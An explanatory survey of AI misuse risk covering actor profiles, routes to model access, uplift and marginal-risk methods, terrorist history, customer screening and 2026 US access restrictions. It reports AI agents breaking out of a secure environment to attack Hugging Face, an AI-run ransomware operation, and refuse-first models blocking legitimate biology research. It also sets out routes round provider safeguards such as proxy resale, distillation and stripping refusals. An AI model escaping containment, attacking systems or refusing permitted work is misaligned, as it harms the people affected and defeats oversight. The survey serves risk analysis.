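# Misuse of AI by malicious actors: who gets access and how the risk is assessed

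## Malicious actors, access to AI and the parts of misuse risk

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people. Examples include using a cloned voice to trick someone into transferring money and, at the most severe end, getting help with a weapon that could kill thousands. A malicious actor is the person, group or state behind the harm. Most current concern is about general-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text and program code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The danger a model poses depends partly on what it can do and partly on who has access to it.

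The field took its present shape from a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. A year later, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues published the results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and they predicted that AI would spread existing attacks, make new ones possible and change what a typical attack looks like. Their clearest example was spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker writes a personal message to each victim, often in the name of a friend or colleague. Convincing messages took research, so attackers had to choose between sending a few of them and sending many crude ones. With software that does the research, they can send many convincing ones. Brundage and colleagues also expected attackers themselves to change, because someone who stays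 anonymous and never sees the victim may be more willing to attack.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the usual reference for the current consensus. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international bodies. They found many cases of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images, but no good figures on how common these are. Criminals and state-linked hackers already use AI, mostly to speed up existing methods. AI-written persuasion works in experiments but is not yet widespread outside them. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report's evidence stops at December 2025, and one finding is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real cyberattack that an AI system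 had carried out from start to finish, but *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) records JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model, in July 2026.

### What counts as misuse

Bengio and colleagues separate misuse from malfunctions, in which a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, and from systemic risks such as job losses, which come from wide use and do not require a culprit. A chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice has malfunctioned, and so has a model that acts against the wishes of the people running it. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in the same month as JadePuffer, AI agents inside OpenAI broke out of a supposedly secure environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage in the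 two cases may look alike to the victim, but a ransomware operation has somebody behind it who wants the ransom, and checks on customers might have stopped that person. Such checks do nothing about a developer's own agents. The distinction blurs when a person secretly trains a model to pursue a hidden aim, which is misuse even if the result looks like a malfunction.

Most of the abilities that malicious actors could misuse are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends, so building models without any harmful abilities cannot solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that a drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives. Similarly, a program that finds security holes helps both the people who patch them and the people who break in, so a safeguard that blocks all such work also blocks the defenders.

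### The actors and what they lack

AI developers often describe malicious actors vaguely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, read the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" with little explanation. Four policies described no actor. Zhang proposes grading actors on six scales: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Grades at the upper end are partly guesswork because few cases exist, but the scales show that different actors lack different things.

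A lone individual has to do all the work, usually with little money and no laboratory, but can keep the plan secret more easily because no accomplice can talk. Knowledge varies widely. One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate with a key to a university laboratory, several months to spare and less than $1,000. Such a person would need little help from a model to understand biology, but might need its help with planning.

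Criminals want income and tend to be impatient. Zhang's example is a gang of five with rented infrastructure, a budget between $50,000 and $1 million, a time horizon of days and little knowledge of its next target. The profit motive also makes some attacks unattractive to criminals. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of sabotage against AI systems, does not rank financially motivated groups among the main suspects, because ransomware and data theft pay better. By the same reasoning, few criminals have a motive to cause a pandemic.

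Terrorist groups pursue political aims, territory or their own survival, and most have been poor. Zhang cites a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, which puts the sect closer to a small state than to an ordinary cell. Most groups are also short of materials and specialist skills, and any recruit who supplies them may inform on the group.

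States have money, staff and patience. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes state-sponsored hackers who stay inside a network for long periods, to spy or to keep a foothold for later. States risk retaliation from their victims if they are caught. AI may still help states despite the resources they already have. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction.

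A diabolical actor is one who wants mass death or ruin for its own sake, and may be a loner, a sect or in principle a government. Other actors usually have a reason to limit the harm they do, since an extortionist needs a victim who can pay and a political movement needs supporters. Only a lack of means and the police hold back somebody who wants everyone dead, so a tool that supplies the means adds more to the danger from this kind of actor than from any other. The number of such people has to be estimated from the historical record.

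It is unsettled whether AI helps weak or strong malicious actors more. In its safety policy, Google DeepMind expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most help towards weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing dispute over whether models mainly turn novices into competent attackers or make experts faster.

### Routes to a capable model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Developers can build safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests or by removing dangerous material from its training data. Other safeguards surround the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, account monitoring, and bans. Safeguards built into the model remain part of it wherever it runs, while the surrounding ones stay on the provider's computers. This difference explains most of the table, which lists the routes in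 order of how much the provider can do, from most to least.

| Route | Trained refusals | Provider's filters and monitoring | Banning the user | Repairing or withdrawing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Work | Work | Works | Works |
| Programming interface | Work | Work | Works | Works |
| Fine-tuning service | Customer's training may weaken them | Work | Works | Works |
| Trusted access | Often relaxed on purpose | Work | Works; identity known | Works |
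| Resold account | Work | Work, but point to the wrong person | Closes the account only | Works |
| Distilled copy | Removable, if copied at all | Work only during the copying | Too late | No effect on the copy |
| Stolen weights | Removable | None | Impossible | Impossible |
| Open weights | Removable | None | Impossible | Impossible |

"Work" in the table means that the safeguard operates, not that it always succeeds. Bengio and colleagues describe one public effort that collected over 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their rules. Monitoring can also miss a harmful project, because the project can look innocent when the provider sees only one piece at a time.

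The chat service and the programming interface both use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines. The programming interface lets a customer's software send requests to the model. It allows far more requests than the chat service, and people often use the model through another company's product instead of dealing with the provider directly. A fine-tuning service also lets customers train the model further on their own examples. The provider keeps the model's parameters, or weights, and can inspect those examples and keep filtering the answers.

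Under trusted access, a provider gives a more capable or less restricted model to people it has checked. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this when it first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request. The check can fail if an approved user turns out to be malicious or if somebody steals their login. Resale also gets around it, because the buyer uses an account that another person opened. The buyer's messages still pass through the filters, but if the provider bans the account, the buyer can pay for another.

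Attackers can also escape a provider's control by copying or stealing its model. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another to copy its abilities. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues foresaw a related method, reconstructing a remote system's parameters from its answers to systematic queries. A provider may notice the unusual traffic while the copying goes on, but it cannot control the copy afterwards. Attackers who steal the weights get the original model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind by December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen model might be more dangerous than an openly released one, since closed models are on average more capable and a developer who relied on filters may have done less to make the model itself safe.

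Open weights give everyone unlimited access, and there is no thief to pursue, as there would be if the weights were stolen. Anyone can download the model, alter it and run it unobserved. The developer has influence only before release, when it can filter the training data, test how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning, or decide not to publish. Hosting sites can later take down dangerous versions, which hinders casual users but not determined ones. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, so an ability that a provider guards closely today may be available for download fairly soon.

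### How the parts combine

Misuse risk depends on who attempts an attack, what AI they can access, how much it helps them and how much damage follows. Analysts who quantify this risk multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success, so a very low value for any factor holds the total down. For example, a group with an excellent plan for making a pathogen can't release one if it has no laboratory. Very different dangers can also have similar totals. Fraud involves a huge number of attempts with a limited loss each time, whereas an engineered epidemic might involve hardly any attempts but a loss that no one can bound. AI can raise the total without giving anyone a new ability, by making an existing attack cheap enough for more people to try.

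Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they have. Suppose two groups of people each have to assemble the same flat-pack wardrobe from the same instructions, and one group can also phone a carpenter. If 80% of that group finish and 50% of the other group do, the carpenter's uplift is 30 percentage points. Professional joiners would show almost no uplift. Uplift therefore depends on the person and the task as well as the tool, so a figure for an AI model means little without the other two. Laws and treaties prevent researchers from setting real weapons tasks, so they set harmless tasks that resemble them, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

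Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. A model can be very useful to an attacker and still add little risk if similar tools are already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned this idea into a procedure for open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the steps: the analyst names the threat, establishes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, shows what the release adds, asks how hard that addition is to defend against, and states the assumptions. Many earlier studies of open-model risk lacked some of these steps. The procedure's first results were low added risk for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable added risk for sexual images made without consent. Models have become far better at finding software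 flaws since that 2024 assessment.

Comparisons made on the day of release go out of date, which is a general weakness of the method. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) objects that such a comparison does not establish what harm a model may cause later, because users go on to fine-tune it and weaken its protections. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, every developer could call its own contribution minor, but the risk would end up 63 per cent higher. Zhang objects that two laboratories that imagine different attackers measure increases in risk from different baselines.

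No single kind of evidence covers every part of misuse risk. The historical record covers people who tried to cause harm, mostly without capable AI. Trials measure how much AI helps people with harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and records of misuse include only the people who were caught. Tests of the models themselves can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026.

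## The historical record of people who sought mass harm

Terrorists have killed many thousands of people with guns and bombs, but only a handful of private groups and individuals have seriously sought weapons that could kill on the scale of a war or an epidemic. Their history is the main evidence on how common such actors are and what has stopped them so far.

### Who would want it

In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) rules out most terrorists and states as candidates because their aims, such as a united Ireland or control of the Middle East, require a surviving population. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres argues that anyone who would deliberately cause human extinction must both be willing to die and want everyone else to die. Suicide bombers usually meet only the first condition, because they die for a group they expect to survive.

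Torres's list also includes sects that hope to save the world by destroying it, radical environmentalists who regard human extinction as the only way to rescue other species, and people who take negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about minimising suffering, to the extreme conclusion that nobody should exist. The last group is individuals with a private grudge, such as school shooters, which Torres suspects is the largest. The list is based on ideologies and individual cases, so it does not estimate how many such people there are, and nobody seems to have produced a reliable estimate.

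The two conditions are also very strict, because they exclude anyone who would kill millions without wanting extinction. In a 2020 essay on malevolent actors, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann worried more about sadistic or psychopathic people who gain power. Hitler, Stalin and Mao did not want to end the world, but each caused millions of deaths through the state he controlled.

### Aum Shinrikyo

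Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a private group that wanted mass death and had the money to pursue it. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had shown little interest in the sect's biological programme, which appeared to have hurt no one.

The sect grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a gradual turn to violence. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and the leaders hid the death. They then killed a friend of his who wanted to leave the sect, and later a lawyer for members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. Asahara first taught that his followers would avert the apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and,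 after a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections, that they should bring it about. Because they expected to survive, Aum's members would not meet Torres's conditions.

Few terrorist groups have had resources comparable to Aum Shinrikyo's. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), by staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites a Japanese government estimate that the group had about $1 billion in assets. Most experts interviewed for it put Aum's worldwide membership between 40,000 and 60,000. Aum recruited graduates of leading universities, and its science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members. Its chief scientist is said to have joined because the sect had better research facilities than his university.

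The biological programme failed anyway. Members released large amounts of material they hoped was deadly, but no one seems to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks they probably never had a dangerous agent, and would have failed at later steps if they had. Asahara came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

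Aum Shinrikyo used sarin from its chemical programme to kill at least five people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and attacked the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, quotes a toll of 13 dead and 6,252 injured for the Tokyo attack. The injury figure may overstate how many people were poisoned. According to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), 3,227 people went to hospital and 493 were admitted, and many of the others were frightened rather than poisoned.

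Danzig thought the two programmes had such different results because they needed different kinds of skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said at the study's launch, as Global Security Newswire reported in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A trained chemist could rely more on written instructions. Specialists use the term tacit knowledge for skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. If tacit knowledge was what Aum lacked, a model that only supplied facts would not have helped it much.

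Many of the failures came from how the group was organised. In the summary that Wittes reprinted, Danzig and colleagues observe that the leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which kept it secret but excluded members with useful skills. A strict hierarchy made the programmes easy to start and fund, but it also left people with poor judgement in charge of them.

The very limited pressure from police also mattered. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. The leaders expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities. By late 1994 chemical evidence linked an Aum building to sarin, but Japan had no law against making poison gas and gave religious organisations strong legal protection, and the police did not confront the sect. When they finally planned a raid, sympathisers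 in the armed forces warned Aum, and according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations staff, the warning prompted the subway attack.

Despite its incompetence, the Aum sect kept trying after accidents and failures, and some of its attempts eventually worked. Danzig and colleagues therefore suggest treating a group's failed attempts as a warning.

### Lone attackers and jihadist groups

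A lone attacker faces no interference from an organisation but has to rely on their own skills. The two students who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 had also planted bombs in a cafeteria holding 488 students, but the bombs failed to explode. The case suggests that a death toll can reflect an attacker's competence more than the number of people they wanted to kill. Torres argues that limited means have so far held back people who want to cause mass harm.

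Occasionally, someone has both the skill and the intent to cause mass harm. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial.

Jihadist groups have far more people than a lone attacker, but they have mostly kept to simple weapons. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), report that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A new weapon that fails costs money and may expose the group, so leaders prefer weapons they know. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s, but Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), find that it has yet to show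 a serious ability to use such weapons.

Terrorists have been quicker to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers in the nineteenth century to social media in the twenty-first, though sometimes after a delay. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda still preferred web forums to social media. Three years later, the group was moving to social media in earnest.

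The Islamic State was more inventive with weapons. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke describe a typical course in which a group experiments clumsily, refines its methods and makes a breakthrough, and governments then develop countermeasures. The Islamic State improved its vehicle bombs by trial and error and built armed drones without help from any state. But its vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because many of its engineers had died. An AI model might have preserved some of their knowledge, though probably not their practical skills.

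The group's supporters first used AI for propaganda, making images from about 2023. In June 2025 the Afghan branch said in its magazine that using AI was a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The magazine's practical advice was tame, and included asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke warn against taking too much comfort from this, because supporters usually experiment before official approval comes.

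### Why wider access makes rare intent matter

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains why even the few people who want a catastrophe could matter. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need material that is very hard to produce, which has kept them out of private hands. If they were easy to make, somebody would use one out of hatred, for extortion, because of a delusion or just to see what happened. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

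Suppose a fixed share *p* of people would cause a catastrophe if they could, and *n* people have the means. If each person's intent is independent of everyone else's, the chance that at least one of the *n* has the intent is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses an invented value of one in ten million for *p*.

| People with the means | Expected number with the intent | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
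| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |

People are no more malicious in the last row than in the first, but many more of them have the means. The same arithmetic applies to accidents. In an invented example from Torres, 500 people each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of setting off a doomsday device by mistake, so the chance of disaster within the decade is about 99 per cent.

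Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, there is limited preventive policing, limited global governance and a wide range of human motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

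How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, he thinks a single group's success would probably bring down civilisation within a few years. He notes that Aum and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

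### Objections to the argument

In the formula, people with the means are as likely to want a catastrophe as anyone else. They may be much less likely to, because someone who spends years training as a scientist usually has a career to lose. If the invented share were ten times lower among skilled people, the 63 per cent in the table would fall to about 10 per cent. Aum's chemists show that the share is not zero. An AI model that supplied the skill would also weaken this protection, because people who wanted mass harm would no longer need the training.

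Another objection is that most attempts fail. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the original 63 per cent would drop to about 1 per cent. Aum's biological programme and al-Qaeda's research both suggest that the success rate has been low. But that rate could rise if AI helps with the steps where earlier groups failed, and a persistent group can try more than once.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom's paper of the same name, he writes that he has yet to see a data series in which small groups do more damage over time, whether with guns, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that planning around extreme cases produces bad policy. His point about the data is a fair objection to the claim that technology has already made small groups more destructive. It is a weaker objection to forecasts about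 new tools, because any increase in damage would show up only after people had used them.

The size of the risk cannot be determined from history, partly because there are so few cases. Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's and the letters of 2001. A long period without a catastrophic attack is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of such an attack were 9.5 per cent every year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of thirty years passing without one. Many foiled plots never become public, as Broekaert and Clarke note, so the known cases may be unrepresentative. Almost all of the record also comes from a time when an attacker who lacked a skill had to learn it or recruit someone who had it.

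### The 2026 dispute over terrorism

Several analysts writing in 2026 expect gradual change. Byman and Subrahmanian think AI will make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but that they will still need nerve, money, trust and experience. Glazzard and colleagues find little evidence that AI gives terrorists new methods of attack, and they recall earlier false alarms. Fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and President Obama warned of cyberattacks by al-Qaeda in 2009. Terrorists turned to knives and vehicles instead, and no one has confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. False alarms divert money and attention from more likely threats.

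Fishman expects a bigger change, arguing that AI and cheap drones will let ever smaller groups hit chosen targets from a distance. Armies hesitate to use autonomous weapons that might strike the wrong people, but terrorists who attack civilians can tolerate more mistakes, so a weaker, freely downloadable model may be good enough for them. Al-Qaeda's failure to develop mass-casualty weapons does little to refute this argument, which doesn't depend on them. Fishman discloses that he has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded a company that sells safety tools to AI developers.

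One can expect ordinary terrorism to change gradually and still worry about diabolical actors. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves think cults and nihilistic individuals pose a greater biological danger than established terrorist groups, which have supporters to protect. The caution of established groups is therefore a poor guide to what cults and nihilistic individuals would do with better tools.

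Ryan Brobst, in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), thinks that AI companies focus too much on weapons of mass destruction. Conventional attacks already kill thousands of people every year, and many fail through incompetence or bad logistics, which AI could help to fix. To show how much deadlier such attacks could be, he compares the Boston Marathon bombing (5 dead) with the Oklahoma City bombing (168), and the San Bernardino shooting (14) with the 2015 Paris attacks (130). Brobst attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. The comparison probably exaggerates what information alone can do, since the Oklahoma City bombers had military training and the Paris attackers had the Islamic State's support. Still, an attacker who closed only part of the gap could kill many more people.

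Brobst wants companies to take conventional weapons about as seriously as weapons of mass destruction, and to strengthen safeguards on requests such as translating weapons manuals. But these requests are dual use, because soldiers, historians and journalists also translate such manuals.

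## How developers and governments decide who may use a model

Companies that run hosted models consider the customer as well as the wording of a request, because a historian and a bomb-maker can send the same request. They choose which countries to serve, whose identity to check and who may use a stronger or less restricted model. In 2026 the US government began to make some of these choices too.

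### From structured access to trusted access

A developer can publish a model or keep it secret. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described a middle option called structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets other people use it remotely. OpenAI had done this since 2020 with GPT-3, an early large language model that customers could use only through a programming interface. Under Shevlane's approach, the developer has to restrict what people do with the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by altering or copying it.

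Under structured access, a developer can still apply the same rules to every customer, but those rules then have to be strict enough for the most dangerous customer it can imagine. Trusted access relaxes the rules for people the developer has checked. For example, someone who defends a hospital's network needs a model that will look for security holes in it, and a vaccine researcher needs one that will discuss viruses in detail. Anthropic applied the idea to whole models in 2026. It offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards against hacking and lets only selected organisations use the more powerful Mythos.

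Independent evaluators, who test models from outside the company, may need deeper access than any customer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends questions and sees the answers. Grey-box access also reveals some of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access adds the weights, the training data and the developer's documents. Deeper access allows better tests but also means more could be stolen. Hurel and colleagues therefore borrow some established rules of computer security: give people only the access their job requires, limit how long they have it, and plan as if somebody has already broken in.

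### The checks a customer meets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's checks and how people got around them between December 2025 and August 2026. The first check is the user's location, because Anthropic does not support use from some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Proxy services get around this check by sending their customers' requests through accounts that appear to be elsewhere.

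When an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require the holder to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but it lets an abuser use the model until their account looks suspicious. Even a verified account can still be misused, because someone who steals a company's access key also gains the trust given to that company.

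The provider then decides which models the customer can use and what those models will refuse. Once the customer starts work, automated classifiers flag suspicious requests, and other systems look for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them, because banning them one at a time leaves the rest running. It also shares what it learns with the authorities and other AI companies where it thinks this appropriate, which matters because a banned customer can go to a competitor.

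All of this assumes that the provider can tell who its customer is. Over ten days, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One of these customers was analysing footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and Anthropic thinks this customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. The customer did not know that the answers came from an American model, and Anthropic had no chance to check the customer.

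### Why screening mostly flags innocent people

Suppose a service has a million users, ten of them malicious, and a very good check catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the innocent users. The check would still flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand of its flags would be correct.

In general, the chance that a flagged user is malicious is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of users who are malicious, *s* is the share of malicious users the check catches, and *f* is the share of innocent users it flags. In the table, the ten malicious users stay the same and only *f* varies.

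| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Malicious people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 47% |

Catching the tenth malicious user would barely change the last column. There are so many innocent users that a flag is reliable only if the false alarm rate is tiny.

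A flag can still be useful if the provider treats it as a reason to look more closely. Banning everyone in the first row would cut off 10,000 people to stop nine. Reviewing each case for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one employee's time. A second check with the same accuracy would leave about eight malicious users and 100 innocent ones if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistakes, because the same unusual but legitimate work can set off both.

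The false alarms therefore fall unevenly. A filter for biological weapons will seldom flag an accountant, but it may repeatedly flag someone who studies dangerous bacteria. If half of the 10,000 false alarms fell on a community of 20,000 pathogen researchers, the check would flag a quarter of that community. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle on using frontier AI in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." LatchBio argues that refuse-first models disrupt legitimate research and make biologists trust AI tools less. Boyle's complaint is unsurprising given the arithmetic above, but one person's complaint can't establish how common the problem is.

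Under trusted access, a biologist can prove their identity, employer and research purpose once, and the provider can then relax the filters that would otherwise interrupt their work every day. However, a malicious person who passes the check receives more help than an ordinary user would. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had the kind of job that would help someone pass such a check. Continued monitoring and permissions limited to a particular project would reduce this danger but would make access somewhat less convenient.

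Screening is more likely to succeed against organised abuse. When one company runs thousands of fake accounts, the accounts tend to share patterns of use and infrastructure, so evidence against one also counts against the others. A lone attacker with one ordinary account leaves much less evidence.

### The American restrictions of 2026

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview before any government ordered it to. The company warned that Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could use it as a weapon, and it kept the model from the general public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the warning to Washington in April. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, later complained that Amodei had alarmed everyone, though Sacks accepted that there was some truth in the warning.

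Officials became more concerned, and in June the president signed an executive order on AI oversight. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the order set up a framework for the government to spend up to 30 days checking the most advanced models for national security risks before release. Developers would take part voluntarily, and the details were still unfinished late that month.

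Amodei proposed a stricter approach on 10 June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for frontier models to be rigorously tested and audited, and for their release to be "blocked or reversed" if they were not safe enough. Two days later the government reversed one of Anthropic's own releases.

The 12 June directive, an export control order, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had unveiled days earlier. Anthropic disabled both models for all users, including Americans. It may have had little choice, since a provider can know a customer's card number and address without knowing their citizenship. According to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), the government was worried about misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other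 countries of concern.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. An anonymous source cited by the South China Morning Post said more than 100 companies and institutions would get access, including many of the largest American corporations. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though Anthropic had presented it as a safer version of Mythos. This makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who used the models than if they aimed to restrict the more dangerous one. They could approve a list of organisations for Mythos, whereas Fable was meant for anyone.

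OpenAI announced on the same day that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 20 customers had access at first, and the company did not name them. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But the company was less sure what people might achieve by combining the model with other tools. It accepted the limit as a temporary step and objected to making government approval the "long-term default".

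Some security experts thought the restrictions had no basis. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the facts justified the action against Fable. Stamos now works for an AI security company, and his claim about the whole industry is hard to check. But the government had interrupted a public product for two weeks, so critics could reasonably expect an explanation.

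### What applies at the end of 2026

By September, the public could use Fable again, but not the Mythos models. Anthropic itself imposed the next major restriction. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were not good enough for more capable models. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

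The pause has no announced end date. Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough, and customers can meanwhile keep using the models it has already released. The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

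These are one company's decisions and don't bind its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's practices to attract staff and customers, but he also calls for a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators. Under the proposal, as Johnson reports it, Congress could empower a federal centre to decide when developers must pause. At the end of November, there was a voluntary federal vetting framework alongside the companies' own rules.

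### Rebuilding a withheld tool

Withholding a tool offers little protection if an attacker can easily build another one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to study whether AI agents that write and run code could rebuild specialised biology tools from published descriptions (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*).

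The study tested four agents: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two with open weights, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Each worked without internet access and had 12 hours and a single graphics processor to build and train its tool. The agents received training data and either the abstract of the original scientific paper or the whole paper. Each agent made three attempts at each of three tools with each level of information, for a total of 72 scored attempts. A score of 100 per cent means the rebuilt tool matched the original on one chosen measure.

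| Tool | Purpose | Original code | Average scores with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed molecular design tool | Designs drug-like molecules | Closed | 99–101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Finds a sequence for a given protein shape | Public | 77–110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generates protein structures | Public | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

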